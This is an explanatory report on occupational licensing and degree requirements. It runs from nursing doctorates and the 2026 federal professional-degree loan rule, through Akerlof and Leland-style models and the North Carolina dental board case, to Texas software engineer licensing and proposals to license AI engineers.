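Nurse practitioners are nurses with graduate training who diagnose patients and prescribe drugs. In 2004 the American Association of Colleges of Nursing (AACN) called for the Doctor of Nursing Practice (DNP) to replace the master's degree as their entry qualification by 2015. DNP courses put more emphasis than master's courses on leadership, health policy and improving the quality of care.

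The AACN had no power to enforce the date. State boards kept licensing nurse practitioners with master's degrees, and private certifying bodies kept accepting those degrees. Even the AACN's accrediting arm continued to approve master's programmes. A nursing school that dropped its master's course would therefore have lost applicants to its competitors, as reforming medical schools had in the nineteenth century.

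As the deadline approached, AACN commissioned the research organisation RAND to find out what was holding schools back. In *The DNP by 2015*, Auerbach, Martsolf and colleagues studied the schools' choices between October 2013 and April 2014. Most schools valued the degree, but many were unsure that students or employers wanted it, and some lacked the staff and money to teach it. The association conceded in its *Talking Points RAND Study on the DNP by 2015* that many schools were choosing to keep both degrees.

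Nurse anaesthetists did move to a doctorate. Their accreditor required all students entering its programmes from 2022 to be on a doctoral course, and the schools complied. Both groups of advanced nurses had similar arguments for a doctorate, so the accreditor's rule is the most likely reason for the different result.

The DNP has still grown quickly as a voluntary degree, from 70 students in 2003 to 41,831 in 2023, according to *Educational preparation of primary care nurse practitioners and outcomes for patients*. The paper also notes that DNP courses take up the time of scarce nursing teachers. A teacher assigned to supervise doctoral projects is not available to train new nurses.

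The campaign began before anyone could know whether the DNP helped patients. About a decade after the AACN set its target, the RAND team was still recommending that the association study graduates' effect on patient care. Nurses with master's degrees, whose training the DNP was meant to improve on, had already done well in a randomised trial. *Primary Care Outcomes in Patients Treated by Nurse Practitioners or Physicians* (Mary Mundinger and colleagues, 2000) reports that trial, which assigned patients in New York to a nurse practitioner or a physician with the same authority to treat and prescribe. Among 1,316 patients, health after six months did not differ significantly between the two groups. Many missed diagnoses would not show up within six months, but the result makes it harder to argue that a master's degree left nurses unfit for ordinary primary care.

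Supporters of the DNP can point to projects that its graduates have led. *The Impact of Doctor of Nursing Practice Education on Career Advancement*, a review of published research, cites new hand-hygiene procedures that cut infections by 30 percent and better discharge planning that cut readmissions by 12 percent. It also notes that many such projects are poorly measured. Successful projects are more likely to be published, and nurses with master's degrees might have run the same ones. The DNP may be useful for redesigning a hospital's procedures but unnecessary for routine care such as treating sore throats.

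State law gives nurse practitioners with a DNP no wider powers than those with a master's degree. About half the states let nurse practitioners work without a physician's supervision, whichever degree they hold.

### Qualifying without a doctorate in Britain

British doctors usually enter medical school straight from secondary school and graduate after five or six years with bachelor's degrees in medicine and surgery. People call them "doctor" by custom, and a British MD is a research degree. New doctors work under supervision for a year before full registration, and for several more years before they can become general practitioners or consultants. Pharmacists complete a four-year master's degree and a year of supervised training, and take an examination. Solicitors in England and Wales need a degree in any subject or an equivalent qualification, must do two years of relevant work and must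 pass a national examination.

Britain requires lower degrees than the United States for pharmacists and physiotherapists but does not give them narrower prescribing powers. From 2026, British pharmacists who train under the current standards can prescribe independently as soon as they register. In most American states, a pharmacist with a doctorate can prescribe only certain drugs or under an agreement with a physician. British physiotherapists, who usually hold a bachelor's degree, have been able to qualify as independent prescribers since 2013.

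So a country can license these occupations, and give them considerable freedom, without requiring a doctorate. But the comparison cannot show that the longer American courses achieve nothing, because British students specialise earlier at school, continue training long after the degree, and mostly go on to work in a national health service that can supervise them. Any difference in national death rates would reflect these factors as well as diet, income and access to care.

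A comparison within American hospitals avoids many of these problems. In *Quality of Care Delivered by General Internists in US Hospitals* (2017), Yusuke Tsugawa and colleagues studied 1.2 million hospital admissions of patients aged 65 or over. After adjusting for differences between patients and hospitals, they found that 11.2 percent of those treated by graduates of foreign medical schools died within 30 days, compared with 11.6 percent of those treated by American graduates. Many foreign schools award a bachelor's degree in medicine, but these doctors had also passed the American examinations and completed a competitive residency. The study suggests that a good doctor can start with a shorter degree if the later stages are demanding, which would favour putting effort into examinations and supervised practice.

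### The 2026 definition of a professional degree

Since 1 July 2026, the label "professional" has determined how much an American graduate student can borrow from the federal government. Associated Press reporter Binkley (2026) explains in *Nursing gains 'professional' label for student loans after judge's ruling* that graduate students could previously borrow up to the full cost of their degree. New students on professional degrees can now borrow $50,000 a year and $200,000 in total. Other graduate students can borrow $20,500 a year and $100,000 in total. Over a three-year Doctor of Physical Therapy (DPT) degree, a student could borrow $150,000 if the degree counts as professional and $61,500 if it does not.

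Congress took its definition of a professional degree from an existing regulation, which sets three conditions. The degree must show that its holder has completed the academic requirements for beginning practice in a profession and has more skill than a bachelor's degree normally requires. The profession must also generally require a licence. The regulation gives ten examples, including the MD, the JD and the PharmD.

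The Department of Education's final rule, *Reimagining and Improving Student Education*, published on 1 May 2026, made the definition of a professional degree much narrower. Such a degree would generally have to be a doctorate, take at least six years of higher education in total, and belong to the same group as a listed field in the government's classification of courses. The rule listed the original ten fields plus clinical psychology, and left out physical therapy and nursing.

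Some commenters objected that their fields had moved from a master's to a doctorate, as fields already on the list once had. The department replied that "credential escalation alone" was no reason to include a degree. The PharmD had also replaced a shorter degree, but it was among the original examples. The department accepted that graduate nursing degrees might meet the three basic conditions, but excluded them because they were not similar enough to the listed degrees, whose holders can eventually practise without supervision by another profession.

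On 24 June a federal judge, Beryl Howell, suspended the added conditions. *Court Ruling Suspends RISE Definition of Professional Degree*, from NAICU, an association of private colleges, reports that she found the department had no authority to add to a definition Congress had fixed. Some of Congress's examples, including the old LL.B., failed the new conditions. The ruling leaves the three basic conditions in force for now, and the 11 listed fields remain eligible.

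Five days later the department issued an interim list of 29 programmes in Federal Student Aid's *Update to List of Professional Degree Programs Due to Court Order* (2026). It includes the DPT, the DNP, and master's degrees in nursing and physician assistant studies. Farrington reports in *Your Degree Decides If You Can Borrow $20,500 Or $50,000 A Year* that the list was still in use in late November, though schools do not have to offer the higher loan limits. The last written argument in the case was due on 4 December, and the *Professional Degree Program Definition Timeline* (2026) from NASFAA, the association of student aid administrators, gave no date for a final decision. Cecil notes in *What's Next for the Graduate vs. Professional Loan Fight* (2026) that other lawsuits and several bills in Congress could also change the definition.

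### What a new degree would need to qualify

A doctorate in AI safety would fail even the court's easier version of the test, despite its title, because the work requires neither a licence nor a particular degree. The loan programme could recognise a two-year master's degree, but only once states generally required a licence for the work and entrants needed the degree to obtain it.

A university with an unlisted degree can ask the department for a decision, as the law firm Thompson Coburn advises in *RISE Clarity, or Confusion?* (2026). If the department wins its case, a course classified under computing would fall outside the permitted groups, which are mostly in health, and the department would have to add the field through new rulemaking. It has said it could do this for degrees that did not exist when Congress passed the law.

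The department says it uses the label only to set loan limits, not to judge an occupation's worth. It received more than 80,000 comments on the proposed rules, and many commenters from excluded fields feared that employers and insurers would treat the label as a mark of status. The higher limit also gives an occupation a new financial reason to seek a licence, whether or not the public needs one. Universities would have a financial reason to support licensing too, because students who can borrow $50,000 a year can pay higher fees than those who can borrow $20,500.

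## When does an entry standard raise quality, and when does it only raise fees?

Licensing midwives saved lives even though most licences required little, while doctorates for pharmacists and physical therapists added years of study without clear benefit to patients. Economic models help explain the difference. In these models, an entry standard does the most good where clients cannot judge quality themselves, but even there it can do harm if it is too high or tests the wrong thing.

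### How hidden quality can destroy a market

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains the basic problem using second-hand cars. The owner of a used car knows whether it is a good one or a bad one (a "lemon"), but buyers do not, so they offer a price that suits the average car. That price is too low for the owners of the best cars, who keep them. The average car on sale is now worse, so buyers offer less, and the owners of the next-best cars withdraw too. Akerlof showed that this can go on until nobody trades, even though buyers value every car more than its owner does.

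He named institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, brand names, restaurant chains and the licensing of doctors, lawyers and barbers. He also warned that these institutions can concentrate power, with bad effects of their own.

In 1979 the economist Hayne Leland applied the argument to the professions in *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing*. He found that a legal minimum level of quality can leave society better off, though it is not generally the best possible remedy. It is most likely to help where good quality costs little to provide and clients care a great deal about differences in quality, place little value on poor service, and will keep buying at a higher price. But he concluded that a profession that sets its own minimum will probably set it too high.

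### A worked example

The following numbers are an illustration, not data. They rescale Akerlof's model of the car market to a profession.

The quality, q, of the people who could practise is spread evenly from 0 to 1. A practitioner of quality q could earn q in another job, and her work is worth 1.5q to a client. She therefore creates a gain of 0.5q by practising, and if everyone practised the total gain would be 0.25. Clients see only the average quality of the people in practice, and there are enough clients to bid the fee up to what they believe the service is worth.

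Suppose there is no standard and the fee is p. Only people who could earn less than p elsewhere will practise, so their quality runs from 0 to p and averages p/2. Their work is worth an average of 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, to clients, which is less than the fee. This is true at any fee, so clients refuse to pay and the market collapses.

If the law bars anyone with quality below 1/3, everyone who qualifies is willing to practise at a fee of 1. Their average quality is 2/3, which makes the service worth exactly 1 to clients, so clients are willing to pay the fee. The total gain is 0.22, out of a possible 0.25.

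If the minimum rises to 0.9, average quality rises to 0.95 and the fee to 1.425. But only a tenth of the potential practitioners remain, and the total gain falls to about 0.05. For a practitioner whose quality is 0.9, the gain (the fee minus what she could earn elsewhere) rises from 0.10 to 0.525.

| Rule | Average quality in practice | Fee | Total gain | Gain to a practitioner of quality 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
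| No standard | Nobody practises | None | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum of 1/3 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Minimum of 2/3 | 0.83 | 1.25 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Minimum of 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.425 | 0.05 | 0.525 |
| Clients can see each person's quality | 0.5 | 1.5q each | 0.25 | 0.45 |

Under each of these rules, the fee matches average quality, so clients get what they pay for. The minimum of 0.9 is still wasteful because it shuts out people of middling quality whose work was worth more to clients than it cost. So a standard isn't justified just because quality has risen as much as fees. It also matters how much useful work has been lost.

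The collapse depends on how much clients value the service. If they valued it at 2.5q instead of 1.5q, they would pay 1.25 for average quality with no standard, and everyone would practise. A minimum of 1/3 would then only reduce the total gain. The collapse also depends on better practitioners having better alternatives, which is why they leave when the fee is low. Metzger, in a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), found that several of Leland's conclusions fail under a different assumption about these alternatives, including that licensing is always desirable. In AI safety the original assumption seems reasonable, since a good evaluator could usually earn well building AI systems.

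Jonathan Berk, a finance professor, goes further. In an account from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2018), he argues that clients who know some practitioners are charlatans simply pay less, and that forcing the charlatans out reduces competition and raises prices. He and his co-author also found that publishing information about practitioners' quality hurts consumers. His argument is a good reason not to assume that any bad practitioner justifies a licence, but it holds only if enough good practitioners stay at the lower price, and in Akerlof's market they leave.

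### Who votes for a higher standard?

In the example, each practitioner wants the minimum as high as possible without excluding herself. Suppose the practitioners who meet the minimum of 1/3 could vote on a new one. Half of them have quality above 2/3, so a majority would support raising the minimum to just under 2/3. The fee would rise to about 1.25, and the total gain would drop from 0.22 to 0.14. This is a simple version of Leland's warning about professions that set their own standards. The majority need not be cynical, since they can truthfully say that quality will go up.

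Grandfathering removes the remaining opposition. Suppose the minimum rises to 0.9 for newcomers only, and clients cannot tell the two groups apart. Once half of practitioners have entered under the new rule, average quality is about 0.81 and the fee about 1.21. Everyone who was already practising earns this higher fee, even a person of quality 1/3 who would fail the new test, because the newcomers have raised the reputation of the whole profession.

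A temporary exemption for existing practitioners, or one that ends with a test of competence, would still avoid a sudden shortage while making them share some of the burden of the standard they asked for.

### When the test does not measure quality

So far we have assumed that the law's standard measures quality perfectly. Suppose instead that the law requires an examination unrelated to quality, which half of all candidates pass at random. At any fee p, the people who pass and are willing to practise still have qualities from 0 to p, with an average of p/2. Clients still value the service at only 0.75p, so the market stays collapsed. The examination only halves the number of potential practitioners.

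A partly accurate test can fail too. If the minimum is 1/3 and everyone above it passes, but so does one in ten of the people below it, the fee falls to about 0.84, the best practitioners leave for other work, and the total gain drops from 0.22 to 0.15. If more than a quarter of the people below the minimum pass, the market collapses again. A licence therefore needs a fairly accurate test to be useful, and it is far from clear whether AI safety has one.

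Certification has an advantage over a licence when the standard is too high. A certificate that requires 0.9 has the same effect on its holders' fees as a licence with the same minimum, but another body could offer a second certificate with a minimum of 0.3. Its holders would have qualities between 0.3 and 0.9, averaging 0.6, and would charge 0.9. The total gain would recover to about 0.23. A licence would make it illegal for this second group to practise. Clients would have to understand the difference between the two certificates, which is easier for a large company than for a patient. According to the blog Healthcare Economist, Leland also thought certification would probably do better than a licence.

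### Training as an investment

Practitioners in these models have a fixed quality, and the standard only sorts them. Most real entry standards, such as a degree, require training, which may change how people work. Shapiro (1986), in *Investment, Moral Hazard, and Occupational Licensing*, treats a licence as a minimum investment in skill. A well-trained practitioner finds it easier to do a careful job, so she is less tempted to cut corners when nobody is watching, a temptation economists call moral hazard. Without a required minimum, practitioners will train too little, because clients cannot see the training and will not pay extra for it.

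In Shapiro's model, clients who care a lot about quality tend to gain from a licence, while clients content with a basic service lose because they must pay for training they did not want. Where clients can observe how much training someone has had, certification does better than a licence because each client can choose whether to pay for it. A diploma is easy to check, so the case for requiring one is weaker than the case for requiring training that an outsider cannot easily verify, such as good supervision.

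*The Effect of Occupational Licensing Stringency on the Teacher Quality Distribution* (Larsen, Ju and colleagues, 2020) reviews research which found that stricter education requirements for child care workers improved the care children received, but that prices rose and fewer children received care.

### What happens in occupations that only some states license?

The broadest evidence on American licensing comes from Kleiner and Soltas (2022), *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, which uses government survey data on 624,723 workers from 2015 to 2018. Kleiner and Soltas treated differences in licensing between states as more or less arbitrary. Minnesota, for example, licenses dental assistants, but Wisconsin does not. They compared an occupation in states where many of its workers held licences with the same occupation in states where fewer did, and with other occupations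 in the same state.

They estimate that moving an occupation from fully unlicensed to fully licensed raises hourly wages by 15 percent and reduces employment by 29 percent. Workers also get about 0.4 more years of schooling and start in the occupation later.

To judge whether the change was worthwhile, Kleiner and Soltas built a model that measures the value of licensing to customers by what they are willing to pay. Customers valued licensed workers more highly, which offset about 80 percent of the rise in prices. Higher wages offset only about 60 percent of what the required training cost workers. Overall, licensing reduced the value that workers and customers got from the occupation by about 12 percent, and workers bore about 70 percent of the loss.

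That result is odd if licences exist to protect workers. Kleiner and Soltas note that grandfathering explains much of it, because incumbents can receive the higher pay without paying for the training. People who enter later or never enter lose out, and they have no vote in the professional association.

Licensing also changed who did the work. Employment fell by about half among the demographic groups whose members switch occupations most often, but hardly changed among those who switch least. Long training is a poor investment for someone who may do the job for only a few years, and AI safety currently recruits many people from other careers.

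These estimates have weaknesses. The loss to customers is not statistically significant. The estimated loss to workers depends on a fall in employment, which became smaller and lost its significance when Kleiner and Soltas compared only similar occupations within a state. The method also assumes that customers can judge what a licence is worth and that nobody else is affected. Benefits to third parties would reverse the overall result only if they were about as large as the benefits customers themselves pay for. Kleiner and Soltas find this implausible for most of the occupations they studied, such as barbers, but it is quite plausible for the safety testing of a powerful AI system.

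Their main result doesn't cover doctors and lawyers, whom every state licenses. Extrapolating to such occupations, they estimated that licensing raises customers' willingness to pay by about 50 percent, enough to make it worthwhile. For occupations that no state licenses, the estimated effect was about zero. Both figures are extrapolations, but they suggest that states have on the whole licensed the occupations where customers value licensing most.

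### Do customers notice a licence?

*Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020) studies a website where Americans hire people for jobs such as plumbing and painting. A customer describes the job, and several professionals send quotes. The customer sees each professional's price, star rating and reviews, and a badge if the website has verified a licence.

Verification usually took a few days, and the delay did not depend on who the professional was, so Farronato and colleagues could compare a professional's chances of getting work just before and just after the badge appeared. They found no significant change, but a professional's first review immediately improved the chances of being hired. In a separate national survey of people who had recently paid for home improvements, fewer than 1 percent put licensing among their top three reasons for choosing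 someone.

Customers may ignore the badge because they assume that the law has already kept out bad workers, so Farronato and colleagues also examined the laws themselves. They scored how strict each state's rules were for each occupation, based on fees, examinations, education, experience and age limits. Oregon's rules for pest control, which require two examinations and $206 in fees, score about average. Rhode Island's rules for plumbers, which require five years of experience, two examinations and $737 in fees, score about one standard deviation higher. Across more than 900,000 requests for work, a one standard deviation increase in strictness was associated with 2.2 percent fewer quotes and 3.2 percent higher final prices. Customers were no more likely to give five stars or use the website again when the rules were stricter.

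Farronato and colleagues reached the same conclusions in the version they published in 2024. In *Does Occupational Licensing Reduce Value Creation on Digital Platforms?*, Blair and Fisher used 21 million observations from another home-services marketplace and found that professionals accepted a smaller share of sales leads where the task required a licence.

The evidence is convincing on prices but less so on quality. A customer can give five stars to an electrician whose wiring will start a fire in ten years. Farronato and colleagues acknowledge that ratings miss hidden dangers and harm to other people, and that even their large sample might not detect rare disasters. They also left out states with no rules for an occupation, so the study compares strict licences with lenient ones. It cannot show the effect of a first, modest standard, which is the kind that brought benefits when midwives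 were licensed.

Morris Kleiner and Robert Kudrle (2000) avoided the problem with ratings by examining the teeth of new Air Force recruits who had grown up in different states. Recruits from states with stricter dental licensing did not have healthier teeth, although dental work cost more there. This study, too, compares strict licences with lenient ones.

### Raising the floor for teachers

An average can hide how a standard affects the best and worst practitioners. In the 1990s and 2000s, American states disagreed about how to get better teachers. Some tightened entry requirements to keep out weak candidates, while others relaxed them to attract able people who would not put up with a long list.

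Larsen and colleagues show that both groups of states could have been right. In their model, all teachers earn the same salary. Weak candidates find a stricter licence especially hard to get, and some give up. Strong candidates can get it more easily but have better-paid alternatives, so some of them give up too. A stricter licence can therefore deter both weak and strong candidates and leave average quality unchanged.

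Researchers recorded 37 kinds of licensing requirement in every state between 1991 and 2007 and matched them to 26,280 new teachers. They measured a teacher's quality by how selective her college was, using its students' average entrance test scores. Among secondary school teachers, a rise of one standard deviation in the strictness of licensing raised quality at the 10th percentile by 0.14 standard deviations. Average quality did not change significantly, and quality near the top fell slightly, but by too little to distinguish from chance. The researchers found no effect among primary school teachers.

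The improvement came from requiring university courses in academic subjects such as mathematics and English. Teacher examinations, courses in teaching methods and background checks had no reliable effect. Unlike the medical reforms after 1910, stricter rules did not reduce the share of non-white teachers. However, an earlier study had found that teacher tests reduced the share of Hispanic teachers.

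This is some of the better evidence that a standard can improve the weakest entrants without driving away the best. But the selectivity of a teacher's college measures academic ability, and findings are mixed on how well that predicts what pupils learn. Requiring academic coursework may also favour graduates of academic colleges almost by definition.

### The defence of licensing

Critics of licensing usually judge it by prices and measurable quality. *The Politics of Professionalism* (2018), by the legal scholars Sandeep Vaheesan and Frank Pasquale, argues that this leaves out most of what licences are for. Vaheesan and Pasquale think economists and antitrust officials treat licences for florists and beekeepers as if they were typical.

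Their best argument is that bad work can also harm people outside the transaction. If a landlord hires a cheap, unlicensed plumber and the pipes leak, the neighbours suffer as well. In the worked example, suppose each practitioner also does harm worth 0.5(1 − q) to outsiders, so that the worst practitioners do the most. The best minimum then rises from 1/3 to 1/2, which is still far below 0.9. Clients would not ask for this stricter standard themselves, because they do not bear the harm.

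They also doubt that customers would benefit from abolishing licences. If hospitals could hire less-trained nurses for lower pay, managers and shareholders might keep the savings. They don't trust online ratings as a substitute either, since people can manipulate them and a newcomer has to practise on somebody before earning any. They think the poor would end up with the untested practitioners. This worry is reasonable for medicine but weaker for house painting, where a bad first job does limited damage.

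Vaheesan and Pasquale cite an investigation that counted 43 deaths over ten years in unlicensed day care facilities in Virginia. Without the death rate in licensed facilities, we cannot tell how many of those children licensing would have saved.

Their most distinctive claim is that higher pay for workers is a legitimate purpose of licensing. They compare a licence to a minimum wage or a trade union, which also restrict competition so that workers can bargain with powerful employers. They add that better pay may draw more capable people into an occupation over time, a benefit that studies of short-term prices do not measure.

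Kleiner and Soltas' results are evidence against the first part of this argument. In the occupations they studied, licensing raised wages, but not by enough to cover the cost of the training, and it reduced the number of jobs. A union contract does not usually require a new worker to spend a year or more qualifying. The argument about power may still partly apply in AI safety, where a few very large companies employ many of the practitioners. An evaluator who could lose her licence for approving a careless test would have a stronger reason, and a better excuse, to refuse. That benefit would come from the licence's duties rather than from a shortage of evaluators.

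### *North Carolina Dental Examiners v. FTC*

The problem Leland warned about, professions setting their own standards, came before the Supreme Court in a dispute over teeth whitening. Dentists in North Carolina began offering whitening in the 1990s. By about 2003, salons and kiosks in shopping malls were offering it for less, and dentists complained to the state's Board of Dental Examiners, mostly about the low prices and rarely about injuries to customers.

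Six of the board's eight members were practising dentists elected by other dentists, one was a dental hygienist, and one represented consumers. State law did not mention whitening, but from 2006 the board sent at least 47 letters on official paper ordering the competitors to stop. Many of the letters warned that practising dentistry without a licence was a crime. The board also urged mall operators to evict the kiosks. The competitors left the market. Eight of the ten people who served on the board in those years had earned substantial fees from whitening.

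In 2010 the FTC accused the board of breaking antitrust law, which forbids competitors to band together to exclude rivals. The board replied that it was a state agency. Since *Parker v. Brown* in 1943, the Supreme Court had held that antitrust law does not apply to a state's own decisions to restrict competition, a rule called state-action immunity.

In February 2015 the Court ruled against the board by six votes to three. It held that a board controlled by people active in the occupation it regulates has immunity only if the state has clearly adopted a policy of restricting competition and actively supervises what the board does. North Carolina had not supervised the letters.

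The Court did not require the state to manage a board day by day, and it said that adequate supervision would depend on the circumstances. But it set out some constant requirements for active supervision:

- The supervisor must review the substance of the decision, and not just check that the board followed the right procedure.
- The supervisor must have the power to veto or change a particular decision so that it fits state policy.
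- The supervisor must actually use its judgement. It is not enough that the state could have stepped in.
- The supervisor must not be active in the market that the board regulates.

FTC staff said in guidance later in 2015 that they would expect a supervisor to collect the relevant facts, assess the board's decision on its merits, and approve, change or reject it in writing with reasons. A state can also avoid the issue by giving control of the board to people who do not work in the occupation.

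Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that the board was plainly a state agency and that this should have decided the case. He pointed out that states had put practising doctors and dentists on such boards for over a century because they understood the work. He also predicted that it would be hard to decide when practitioners "control" a board. Vaheesan and Pasquale share some of his concern and want courts to let states license occupations without the risk of antitrust suits.

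The majority's rule seems better, because it lets a state keep its experts as long as someone without a stake in the outcome checks what they do. It may be hard to follow in a technical field, where most of the people who could review a board's decisions also work in the market.

Under the ruling, the FTC or a competitor still has to prove that a board without immunity broke antitrust law. A legislature can also still restrict competition directly. If North Carolina had passed a law that reserved whitening for dentists, the kiosks would have had to close and the FTC could not have sued.

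## Has anyone tried to make software or AI engineering a licensed profession?

Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998, and a national examination followed in 2013. Hardly anyone took it, and the examiners dropped it after 2019. The law let companies employ unlicensed engineers to write their software, so most people who could have qualified did not need a licence. People have proposed licences for AI work, but none exists. The most detailed proposal, Sharma's *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), would require anyone who builds commercial AI products to hold a licence.

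### Texas and the word "engineer"

American states license engineers in all fields under one title, Professional Engineer (PE). A candidate typically needs an accredited four-year degree, four years of experience and passing scores on two exams, one on engineering fundamentals and one on practice in a particular field.

In June 1998 the Texas Board of Professional Engineers recognised software engineering as a field of its own. Texas law restricts the use of the title "engineer", but "software engineer" was already a common job title. Speed, the board's former executive director, explained in *What Do You Mean I Can't Call Myself a Software Engineer?* (1999) that the board expected the restrictions to become a hardship for business and wanted to simplify licensing.

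The licence was still hard to get, because there was no software examination and the board therefore accepted only very experienced people. Applicants needed a degree in engineering, computer science or a similar subject, at least 16 years of engineering experience (12 with an accredited engineering degree), and nine references, five of them from licensed engineers. Wittliff (2012), then president of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), reports in *Finally, a PE Path for Software Engineers* that Texas licensed one software engineer in 1998 and more than 60 others based on their experience. The board closed this route in 2006, and later applicants had to take an examination in another branch of engineering.

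The board did not treat all programming as engineering. Speed says that software for electrical devices, machinery and power systems counted. Financial and business software usually did not, because people could write it without an engineering education, even though its faults could harm the public. The people who wrote it could lawfully call their work "code writing" but not software engineering. Under that definition, the licence would probably not have covered most of the work on a modern chatbot.

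### Why the ACM refused to help

The Texas board asked the two main American computing societies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society, to help it design an examination. The ACM decided in May 1999 that licensing was premature and would not make software more reliable. In June 2000 it left a joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society because the committee's work had become too closely tied to licensing.

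*Not Now, Not Like This*, a statement of the ACM Council's position, describes how an advisory panel reached this view. When the panel asked the Texas board why it wanted to license software engineers, the board said it wanted to assure public safety. The panel's members agreed that no test could do that. An engineer approving a building's design can check it against a building code, but no equivalent existed for programs. Most of the panel feared that if ACM helped with licensing, people would think somebody knew how to guarantee safe software.

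The Council also suspected that the older engineering bodies wanted the fees. Their own fields were attracting fewer people than programming, so software engineers were a promising source of income.

ACM then set up a task force on safety-critical software, meaning software whose failure can injure people. Its chairs, Knight and Leveson (2002), in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?*, report that it unanimously rejected licensing under the PE system. Their main reasons were:

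- The fundamentals examination covered chemistry, fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, which would take time away from computer science.
- Lawsuits by failed candidates had pushed the examiners into using only multiple-choice questions, which could hardly test whether someone can design safe software.
- Examiners revised a paper about every three years, and licences in most states were valid for life, so a licence could long outlast the knowledge behind it.
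- The examination aimed at minimal competence. A harder one would have excluded many people at a time when employers could not find enough programmers.
- The licence did not name a field. Engineers had to judge for themselves which work they were competent to do.
- There was no agreed body of knowledge. An IEEE committee was compiling one, but it had left out the special techniques that safety-critical software needs.

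The complaints about thermodynamics and unnamed fields were specific to the PE system and would not apply to a new licence designed for software. The lack of agreed knowledge is more serious, because any exam needs questions with agreed answers.

A minority of ACM's advisers wanted to help anyway. Some thought states would license software engineers whatever ACM did, and some hoped licensing itself would make the field mature. Sharma now makes the second argument about AI.

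### An examination with 81 candidates

In 2007 NSPE, the Texas board and two IEEE bodies began a joint campaign to license software engineers. They persuaded ten state boards to support a software engineering examination, which the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) first held in April 2013. Wittliff expected it to give thousands of people a way to get a licence.

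Only 81 people took it in the first five annual sittings, according to NCEES. Another 19 registered for April 2018, so the first six sittings attracted at most 100. NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) compares the first-time candidates in April 2017:

| Examination | First-time candidates, April 2017 |
|---|---|
| Chemical engineering | 317 |
| Architectural engineering | 90 |
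| Industrial and systems engineering | 65 |
| Naval architecture and marine engineering | 55 |
| Agricultural and biological engineering | 37 |
| Software engineering | 15 |

NCEES decided in February 2018 to hold the examination for the last time in April 2019. IEEE-USA blamed the fundamentals paper, for which many competent software engineers had the wrong background. Tim Miller, NCEES's director of examinations, also told NSPE that few people with software degrees were taking that paper. More importantly, he added, people will rarely take an examination if state boards do not regulate the work.

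### The industrial exemption

Most of the work fell outside state boards' regulation because the industrial exemption lets engineers work without a licence on their employer's products. *The Texas Engineering Practice Act* applies the exemption to the research, development, design and production of a company's products, expressly including computer software. Speed describes rules that bar exempt engineers from using an engineering title outside the company or offering engineering services to anyone else, and he advised them to practise "title abstinence".

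Knight and Leveson concluded that virtually everyone who wrote safety-critical software would be exempt from licensing. For example, an engineer who writes brake software for a car manufacturer needs no licence because she works on her employer's product, even though thousands of lives may depend on her work. She would need one to do the same work as an independent consultant.

This removed most of the demand for the licence. An employed engineer could already do the job without one, and her employer had no reason to ask for it. A licence would have cost her an annual fee and perhaps exposed her to malpractice claims. Independent consultants had more reason to want one, but they mostly worked for companies that could judge their competence, according to *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing* (2002), by two professors in Texas. None of their students had asked about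 licensing in four years, and their former students said it was practically invisible in the state's software industry. The professors had opposed the licence from the start, but the examination figures support their account.

Demand for licences was higher in fields where the law required a licensed engineer. Knight and Leveson report that in 2001 about 40 percent of civil engineers held a licence, compared with 10 percent of electrical engineers. A state agency must approve the plans for roads and public buildings. A licensed engineer has to authorise those plans, but the rest of the design team does not need a licence.

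Voluntary recognition had little more success in Britain. By 1999, software engineers there had been able to become chartered engineers for almost a decade, through an interview and proof of education and experience. In a note published with Speed's article, the consultant Trevor Burridge wrote that only a small minority of software developers applied. Employers did not ask for chartered status because few applicants had it, so developers had little reason to seek it.

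The American exemption dates from around 1940. Bracken, a former chair of Florida's engineering board, writes that industrial firms and utilities responded to the spread of licensing laws by asking legislatures to exempt their employees. They argued that licensing was unnecessary to protect the public if the firm was liable for its engineers' negligence. Golden (2017), in *NSPE Makes Progress in Campaign Against Exemptions*, repeats the common view that industry accepted the laws in exchange for the exemption.

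The firms' argument has some merit, since a manufacturer can judge an engineer much better than a patient can judge a doctor. But the argument holds only if victims can make the firm pay. Courts often dismiss claims against technology companies early, and no company could compensate everyone harmed by a catastrophe.

NSPE wants states to phase out the exemption. But Wittliff says that the examination's sponsors, including NSPE, decided not to challenge it after companies that employed software engineers had resisted licensing. With the exemption in place, most of the examination's intended candidates did not need a licence.

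Texas could create some demand for licensed engineers without abolishing the exemption. The Act lets the board require that a licensed engineer design and seal certain products if public safety demands it. The board could in principle use this power for one dangerous kind of software without licensing every programmer.

Hadley (2022), in *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States*, reviews this history and concludes that licensing AI developers has poor prospects. She gives more priority to assessing AI systems before release and holding their makers responsible afterwards. The history is evidence that few engineers will seek a licence they do not need. Because so few people held one, we can learn little from it about whether a compulsory licence would make software safer.

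### Who would need Sharma's licence

Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, thinks AI harms people largely because engineers do not know how to build it well or their employers tell them not to. One of her examples is the rush in 2020 to build AI tools for diagnosing Covid-19 and predicting how patients would fare. A review of 731 such models found only five that performed adequately in studies with a low risk of bias. Some hospitals were already using the tools, even though developers had made basic mistakes in training and testing that would count as malpractice under Sharma's scheme.

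Sharma would require a licence of engineers who build AI products for sale. She would exempt academic research and open-source work, in which people publish software for others to use and change. She compares engineers doing exempt work to physicians, who are not practising medicine when they study new treatments in a laboratory. She accepts that these engineers may need other rules.

A licensing board would decide exactly what counts as AI engineering. Sharma is sure that training a model should count, but she leaves open whether collecting the training data or testing the model should, so it is unclear whether people who evaluate AI systems for safety would need the licence she proposes.

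The research exemption is also poorly suited to catastrophic risk. A physician's experiment mostly endangers its participants. A powerful AI model could cause harm while its developer is still testing it or using it internally, and a model that anyone can download may be as dangerous as one a company sells.

### How the licence would work

Under Sharma's proposal, Congress would create a federal board, since AI products cross state lines. The board would include members of the public as well as engineers, and would set the qualifications for a licence. Sharma also wants AI degrees to include compulsory teaching on safety, security and ethics, which few now have.

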